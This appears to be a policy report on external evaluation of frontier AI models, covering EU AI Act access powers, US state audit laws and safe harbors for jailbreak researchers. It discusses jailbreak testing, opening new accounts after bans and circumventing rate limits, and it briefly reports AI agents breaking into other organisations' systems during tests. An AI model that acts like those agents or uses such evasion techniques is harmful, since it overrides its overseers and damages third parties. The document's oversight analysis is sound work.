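| Information | The enclave supplied answers but no explanation of the model or its training | Documents under an NDA, or an auditor in a box for narrow questions about records |
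| Freedom to report | Google could not see the questions or answers; the technical report has no scores | A contractual right to publish the scores and describe the access |
| Effect | No documented change to the model, which was already public | Tests before release, and a duty to respond to the findings |

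## Laws that require developers to admit outsiders

Developers can usually refuse to sign an evaluator's contract, open a supervised room or use an enclave. Legislators have begun to change this, but most new laws on frontier AI only require developers to publish documents about their safety work, and give outsiders no right to check the claims in them. Two laws go further. The EU's AI Act lets regulators demand access to a model, and an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors starting in 2028.

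| Law | What developers must publish | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforcement since August 2026) | A summary of the training data | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same kinds of document, plus audit results | An independent auditor, from January 2028 |

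### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's first power, granted by *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, is to request the records that the Act already makes developers keep, along with anything else it needs to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office can't judge a developer's compliance without reliable information.

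The second power is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on two grounds:

- to check compliance, if the documents were not enough;
- to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after the Commission's scientific panel has formally warned of one.

The AI Office can run the test itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run it. Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that programs use to query a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It does not mention weights.

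The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, makes clear that the Commission can demand a model's weights. It can also demand the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use, and can order the developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests.

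No private evaluator is publicly known to have obtained terms like these for a closed model. These terms would give evaluators deep enough access, and the logging rule would protect their questions without an enclave, as long as the developer obeyed it. The Commission must still match its demand to the purpose of the test, so it could not justify taking the weights just to count how often a model refuses dangerous questions.

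When the Commission picks an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, which is sensible because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models mostly got it by working with developers. A developer can object in writing, but the Commission decides.

The Commission can enforce both powers with penalties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news analysis, notes that the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model in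 the EU or order a recall. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

### How the EU protects the secrets it collects

A developer can't refuse a valid request by citing its trade secrets, but Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires officials and anyone else involved in enforcement to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Appointed experts must show that they have proper security before they start.

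The Commission may still share the material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, that developer also has a right to see the evidence, which may include competitors' documents, such as their training records. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read these documents unredacted, though its employees cannot. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances.

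Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that investigators would have to weigh their needs against legally protected commercial confidentiality, which could weaken oversight. The 2026 rules deal with part of this problem. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, but it must first give the owner a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing it.

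Neither Article 92 nor the 2026 rules require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The public might therefore learn the results only if the Commission took action against the developer.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The Commission can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 1848's copy of the Commission's press release.

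The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered external evaluation as well as security and monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)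 describes further questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information", though Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore used Article 91 but is not publicly known to have used Article 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, but there is no public evidence that the Commission compelled either company to provide them.

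A group of nonprofits, researchers and members of the European Parliament wants the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. This criticism is fair, since a request for information mostly produces more declarations. But it would be odd for the Commission to skip such requests, because Article 92 permits a compliance test only after documents have proved insufficient.

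There is also a legal dispute about when the Commission can step in. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests. Stanciuc's report suggests the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but if the first view is right, it might have to wait for the launch. No court has decided the question.

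### The Code of Practice on external evaluators

The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, commits signatories to hire outside evaluators. The AI Act itself does not require this of developers of general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

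A developer that signs agrees to have qualified, independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.
- The developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

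The first exception saves a developer from repeating months of work for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, much as Boeing decided which changes to point out to the FAA. The second exception was probably necessary when there were few qualified evaluators and should become harder to use as the field grows.

Under the Code, evaluators must get "appropriate" access and information, with 20 business days as a rough guide to the time they need. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they designed their three Access Levels to match these standards. A developer could argue that best practice is whatever its competitors do, which is currently mostly black-box testing for less than 20 days. The AI Office could prevent this by specifying the Access Level it expects for each kind of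 model. It has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission has asked experts about "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models in its *Call for participants*.

After a model's release, the Code also requires its developer to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both if available. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies too. The developer chooses the evaluators using criteria it has to publish, and may not train on their questions without permission.

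Developers also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, for example by suing them or closing their accounts, for running tests or publishing the findings. The evaluator has to meet several conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, misusing people's data or creating a serious danger to the public. It must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with a European project should ask for this limit in its contract, since OpenAI's published terms don't set one.

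### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, and the developer's report on each new frontier model must describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. A developer could apparently comply with the reporting duty by stating that it used no outside evaluators.

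A developer in California can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also sends the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

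The rule on explaining redactions at least lets readers see that something is missing. But nobody outside the company routinely compares the redacted and unredacted versions. If a developer blacked out an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret, the state would probably find out only through an investigation or a whistleblower.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the text of California's SB 53 closely, including on redaction, but the act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. Neither law has a provision for outsiders to test a model.

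Both laws could still help evaluators indirectly. Once a company has published a promise to commission outside tests, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. A public record of which developers use outside evaluators may also embarrass those that don't. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

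### What an Illinois auditor will see

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a shift from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. Like the other two states, Illinois requires a framework and a report on each new model, and allows redactions. It adds an annual audit, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

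Law firms' summaries give the main terms:

- Subject: the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* specifies that the test is "substantial" compliance.
- Access: the auditor must get the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and has to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.
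- Independence: the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, notes that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and that the fee can't depend on the result.
- Publication: a summary and a redacted report have to appear within 30 days, and also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft.
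- Records: the developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

An Illinois auditor could therefore see much that model evaluators usually don't, such as the company's own test results and the records behind a release decision. If the company promises in its framework to test a model for biological-weapons risks before every launch, the auditor can ask for proof that staff ran the test and managers read the result.

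The right to test the model is less certain. An auditor could argue that some queries are necessary to check a claim about safeguards, while the developer could reply that its logs are enough. The audit measures the developer against the Act and the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework might pass easily. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining model risks and mitigations. The first auditors will have to settle how far the audits go, and they should do so in writing before they start.

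The Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to read the unredacted report, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. This is the law's biggest omission. The attorney general might still obtain the report in a lawsuit, and the duty to keep it makes that easier. But officials would first need a reason to sue, and the best reason might be in the redacted text. Legislators who copy the law should require developers to send the full report to a state agency in confidence, and should exempt it from public-records requests.

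### The AI Assurance Levels

The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but financial auditors developed theirs over decades and AI auditors have barely begun. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company supplies | Yes, this is the best current practice |
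| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The Access Levels describe what an evaluator can do with a model, while the AALs measure how far to trust the auditor's conclusion. An auditor with access to the weights might still reach only AAL-1 if it tested a single model and accepted the company's word about everything else.

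The Illinois audit covers the whole company, as AAL-2 does, but an auditor that relied on summaries written by the developer's staff would provide much less assurance. Auditors could voluntarily state in each report which level they reached. Readers would then know whether "no violations found" meant the auditor had searched the records or only asked the developer.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, and want new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. A yearly audit alone would soon be out of date, since a developer may release several models before the next audit. They recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which Illinois does not guarantee.

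### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a law that gives anyone access to frontier models, so federal testing still depends on voluntary agreements. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the proposal that would require the most access, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and supply code, training data and weights on request. Those that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

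DLA Piper also describes the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft that would bring independent audits into federal law. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so this proposal is at an earlier stage than the Hawley–Blumenthal one.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. A new bill should require confidential access, since forced publication could lead to a claim for compensation like Monsanto's.

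### Objections to compelled access

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues' estimates imply that a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend about 0.06% of it on a few weeks of testing, or 1% on a $5 million programme. The shortage of skilled people is a more serious problem. The EU's evaluation unit has roughly one employee for each company that received a request in August, and developers have to assign their own staff to supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation, and that both sides use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

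Security is a better reason for caution, especially where a regulator can demand weights. A government office that held several developers' weights would be an obvious target for spies. The Commission could avoid this risk by testing each model on the developer's own computers, because its rules let it ask for employee-level access without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person needs.

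Critics can also object that an auditor the company chooses and pays will be lenient because, like a private evaluator, it wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of all financial ties, standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. These would help, but the conflict of interest would remain as long as the company could replace its auditor. A state agency could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fee from the developer. The EU's system is closer to this because the Commission appoints its own experts, but the Commission then needs money and staff.

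Developers complain that complying with a different law in every state wastes effort, and some want Congress to override the state laws with a single federal rule. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Illinois audits will go ahead unless Congress or a judge stops them. One national audit would be better than several slightly different ones. But a federal law that overrode the Illinois audit without replacing it would remove the only legal duty in the United States to let an outsider check a frontier developer's safety claims.

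A law reaches only companies that want to do business where it applies. The AI Act covers any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its head office. It could still keep its newest model out of Europe, or use it only internally, where the research exemption might protect it. Giving up the European market would be expensive, though a developer might lose little by keeping a model internal for a few months.

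### Compelled access on the five questions

| Question | The Commission's powers | The Code of Practice | The Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Up to the weights and employee-level access | "Appropriate", which could mean only queries | Records reasonably necessary for the audit; no clear right to test the model |
| Time | The Commission sets the deadline for access; no known evaluation yet | About 20 business days as a guide | Once a year |
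| Information | Strong, with fines for misleading answers | Depends on what the developer considers appropriate | Potentially strong on internal controls and release decisions |
| Freedom to report | No duty to publish the findings | Good for evaluators of released models, with a normal limit of 30 business days on delay | A summary and a redacted report; the state has no explicit right to the rest |
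| Effect | Fines, restrictions or a recall, none of them yet used against a frontier developer | The developer decides on release, but the AI Office can ask how it did so | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones |

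## Safe harbors for researchers who have no agreement

Unaffiliated researchers test released models through ordinary customer accounts. They have found many well-known jailbreaks, as well as ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service. Because they have neither an evaluator's contract nor an Illinois auditor's legal standing, a developer can close their accounts and might sue them.

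A safe harbor protects researchers who have no agreement with the developer if they act in good faith. The main proposal for AI is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

### What an uninvited tester risks

The most immediate risk for these researchers is losing their accounts. A developer's terms of service usually forbid customers from bypassing the model's safeguards, which safety tests often have to do. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of the paper's authors, the artist Reid Southen, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator could plagiarise existing pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Most of the other cases are anonymous, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too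 worried to start testing, so the evidence does not establish how often bans happen.

Breaking the terms can also lead to a lawsuit for breach of contract. In a similar case from social media, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed.

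The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. Three earlier decisions suggest how it might apply to AI:

- In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its computers. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the CFAA.
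- In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington held that merely breaking the websites' terms would not be a crime under the CFAA.
- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose.

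By this reasoning, a researcher who types a jailbreak into their own account is probably safe, while one who opens a new account after a ban is in much more danger. But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of authorization, and a developer might argue that a filter is a barrier like Facebook's. OpenAI has already accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to get evidence, in a 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's lawsuit.

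In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The research has to concern "a security flaw or vulnerability", avoid harm, and serve mainly to promote security or safety. A test of whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not qualify, as Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws, and the department can withdraw it.

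Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused one for "trustworthiness" research on AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

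However, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office helped researchers by finding that section 1201 doesn't cover three common techniques: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a customer can send queries. A researcher who breaks encryption for a purpose other than security could still be liable. The office's view should carry weight in court, but judges don't have to follow it.

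The next set of exemptions will start in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so security researchers will probably keep theirs until 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence.

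| What the researcher does | Terms of service | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends jailbreak prompts from their own account | Usually a breach | Probably lawful, but unsettled | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Gets around a limit on query speed | Usually a breach | Unsettled | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Serious risk | No violation, in the Copyright Office's view |
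| Breaks encryption to study the system | Usually a breach | Serious risk | Forbidden, unless the security exemption applies |

### The two promises proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make a legal promise and a technical one. Under the legal promise, a developer would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed the developer's disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 of the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

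A promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account has been suspended. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would also promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even if the research hurt its interests. It would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would have several duties:

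- Test only the systems that the policy covers.
- Report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- Avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming users.
- Stop on finding other people's private data, report it and delete all copies.

Prompt reporting is a condition of protection here, as it is for pilots who want the FAA to waive a penalty.

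The hardest question is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the developer should not decide alone, since the research may embarrass it. In a lawsuit, a judge could decide. To prevent unfair account suspensions, they suggest that universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions. Because a developer might choose only friendly organisations to approve researchers, they want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government research programme, to help select those organisations.

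A developer can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but not criminal liability. Generating sexual images of children is a crime in many places, even if the researcher only wants to show that a model will do it. Any exemption has to come from government. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can generate such images.

### What developers now promise

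According to the authors' blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though the authors still found the scope ambiguous. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support. But Stanford HAI's February 2025 brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that none of seven leading developers comprehensively protected outside research.

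Anthropic's promise not to sue covers people who find flaws in its computer systems much more clearly than it covers people who jailbreak its models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The May 2026 rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, also exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but neither policy clearly extends the promise to those who do.

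Even for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised the same wording two years earlier. However, Anthropic normally presumes that researchers who follow its rules acted in good faith, and later policy changes don't affect flaws they have already reported.

Both companies pay for some safety research. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics, starting with researchers who had joined an earlier programme. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers, for example, text that hijacks someone else's AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, but researchers can apply to join private contests that OpenAI occasionally runs on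 subjects such as biological risk.

Developers have a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak. When OpenAI started its first bounty in 2023, it argued that model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs", as TechTarget reported. A developer may have to retrain a model to fix one. But a developer that doesn't pay for jailbreaks could still promise not to sue over them, and it would give up very little by doing so. A researcher should therefore check whether "out of scope" means no reward or no legal protection, and save a dated copy of the policy before starting.

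### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations, and in January 2026 it introduced a standard promise for them to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), an adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over the authorized work.

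HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* framework adopts part of the 2024 proposal on judging good faith. The adopter may not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practice and industry standards. This is better than leaving the decision to the adopter's "sole discretion", but no neutral party settles disputes. HackerOne's listed commitments also don't include keeping researchers' accounts open.

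The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a chatbot built on another company's model may need both companies' permission. GitHub, which has its own safe harbor for ordinary software, reduces a similar risk by withholding even anonymous details of a report from an affected company until that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher.

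It is hard to tell who has adopted the AI framework. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Defense Department as customers, but names no adopters. The AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules, and Anthropic still uses its own wording. Researchers can check programmes one at a time for the badge that adopters display.

Adoption of HackerOne's AI safe harbor may be slow, judging by its older one for conventional security research. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an unsigned report from a maker of automated hacking tools, found that 171 of 590 programmes (29%) had adopted the older safe harbor more than three years after its launch. The audit published no underlying data, so the figure is only a rough guide. New programmes get the older safe harbor by default but have to opt in to the AI one. The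 audit also found that 131 programmes banned automated tools and only two explicitly allowed them, which matters to anyone who plans to send a model thousands of prompts by script.

### Flaws that affect several developers

One jailbreak can often work on models from several developers, and many companies may have built products on each model. Anthropic asks researchers who find a shared flaw to send a separate report to every affected organisation. The researcher then has to find each organisation's address, learn its rules and hope that all of them offer the same legal protection.

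*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed that researchers report flaws on a standard form. Developers would accept reports on every kind of flaw, with legal protection for the sender, and a shared system would pass the reports to everyone affected. HackerOne cites the paper as a basis for its AI framework, but legal protection is only one part of the paper's proposal. The shared system would need strict security, because a collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker.

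### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards.

How well a defence would protect AI researchers depends largely on how the law defines a vulnerability. A defence limited to conventional security flaws would not clearly cover someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The US Justice Department's policy does not clearly cover such testing either. The defence would also apply only to criminal charges, so a developer could still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

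### A researcher who publishes a jailbreak at once

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, and she posts it online the same day. The 2024 proposal would not protect her, because she gave the developer no time to respond. That seems right, since thousands of people could use the prompt before the developer blocked it.

A safe harbor should treat a researcher differently if she publishes her finding without the jailbreak prompt. She could report that the safeguards fail on chemical weapons, and how often, which would warn the public without telling attackers much. But if a developer applied Anthropic's rule for security flaws to jailbreaks, she would need written confirmation before disclosing even that the flaw existed. A better rule for AI would keep the attack instructions confidential but let her publish the finding.

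Ninety days is also long enough that the developer may have replaced the model. The EU's Code of Practice promises some evaluators similar protection and normally limits the delay to 30 business days, which is more sensible for most jailbreaks.

The researcher also needs a way to go public if the developer ignores her. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it to publish flaws it finds in another company's software if that company is unlikely to act, or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. But when OpenAI launched its own bug bounty in 2023, outside researchers had to stay silent until its security team authorized publication, which the team aimed to do within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI should be allowed to publish under the same conditions as OpenAI.

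### A researcher whose account a filter closes

Now suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 5,000 messages about suicide to study its replies, and an automated filter closes his account overnight. Nobody has sued him, so the legal promise doesn't help. Longpre and colleagues sketch how the technical promise could work:

1. Before starting, he registers his institution, topic, timeline and account key with the developer.
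2. When the filter flags his account, the developer looks up the registration. It checks that he belongs to a recognised institution, that the messages fit his plan, and that he has followed the disclosure rules.
3. If the developer is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it has to explain why to his institution or supervisor.
4. He can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time, for example 30 days.

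If a researcher never registered, the developer can leave the account closed. This plan is reasonable for a university researcher, but an independent artist like Southen might fail the first check. A nonprofit that vouches for people without a university post would help.

Thirty days is also slow. The researcher may need the same account for other projects, and an entire evaluation might take only 20 business days, which is about as long. The developer could restore ordinary use within two or three days and leave only the disputed tests on hold. The researcher shouldn't open a second account while he waits, because the Copyright Office's finding would protect him only under section 1201, and under *Power Ventures* he might still violate the CFAA.

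### Attackers who pose as researchers

Developers can object that a safe harbor would give attackers an excuse. A criminal who wanted help with malware could register as a student and, if the developer noticed, claim to be testing the model's safety.

The legal promise would do little to protect attackers, because it depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used malware would lose the protection. Serious attackers also tend to hide their identities, so the threat of a lawsuit mostly deters people who use their real names.

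The objection is stronger against the technical promise, because a developer must decide whether to keep an account open before it knows what the user will do. University approval would stop some impostors, but an attacker could steal a student's password. Longpre and colleagues call the problem of telling researchers from attackers "tractable", but accept that the trade-offs need more study.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the researcher's account open while the model's filters continue to block dangerous replies. That would be enough to test how reliably the safeguards work. A researcher who needs to see the dangerous replies should get a contract for a helpful-only version of the model, with accompanying security measures. The developer could also limit queries to keep competitors from using the safe harbor as cover for distillation.

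### What a safe harbor leaves closed

A safe harbor protects people who already have access, but it doesn't give anyone an unreleased model, a helpful-only version, the weights or the developer's internal test results. Longpre and colleagues describe the technical promise as a precondition for earlier and deeper access, not a replacement for it.

Developers can't easily cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse a safe harbor. A researcher might still extract something confidential by accident, such as text from the training data. The researcher's duties to report the flaw promptly and delete private data would limit the damage, and the developer would learn about a leak that any other customer could have found.

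In AI policy, "safe harbor" can also mean a law that shields developers from liability. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect developers who publish specified information about their model from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors or lawyers make while using it. Shielding developers can make it harder for victims to use evidence of harm in court, including evidence that safe harbors for researchers help uncover.

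### Uninvited testing on the five questions

| Question | With an ordinary account | What a full safe harbor would change |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box access to released models, and sometimes fine-tuning | Nothing, except that researchers could safely test the safeguards harder |
| Time | No deadline, but only after release, and a ban can end the work overnight | Fewer sudden bans, and a quick appeal |
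| Information | Whatever the developer has published | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to answer questions |
| Freedom to report | No approval needed, but a risk of bans or lawsuits | Strong after a short delay, if confidentiality covers only attack details |
| Effect | The developer can ignore a report, though publicity may force a response | A clear place to send reports, but no duty to fix the flaw |
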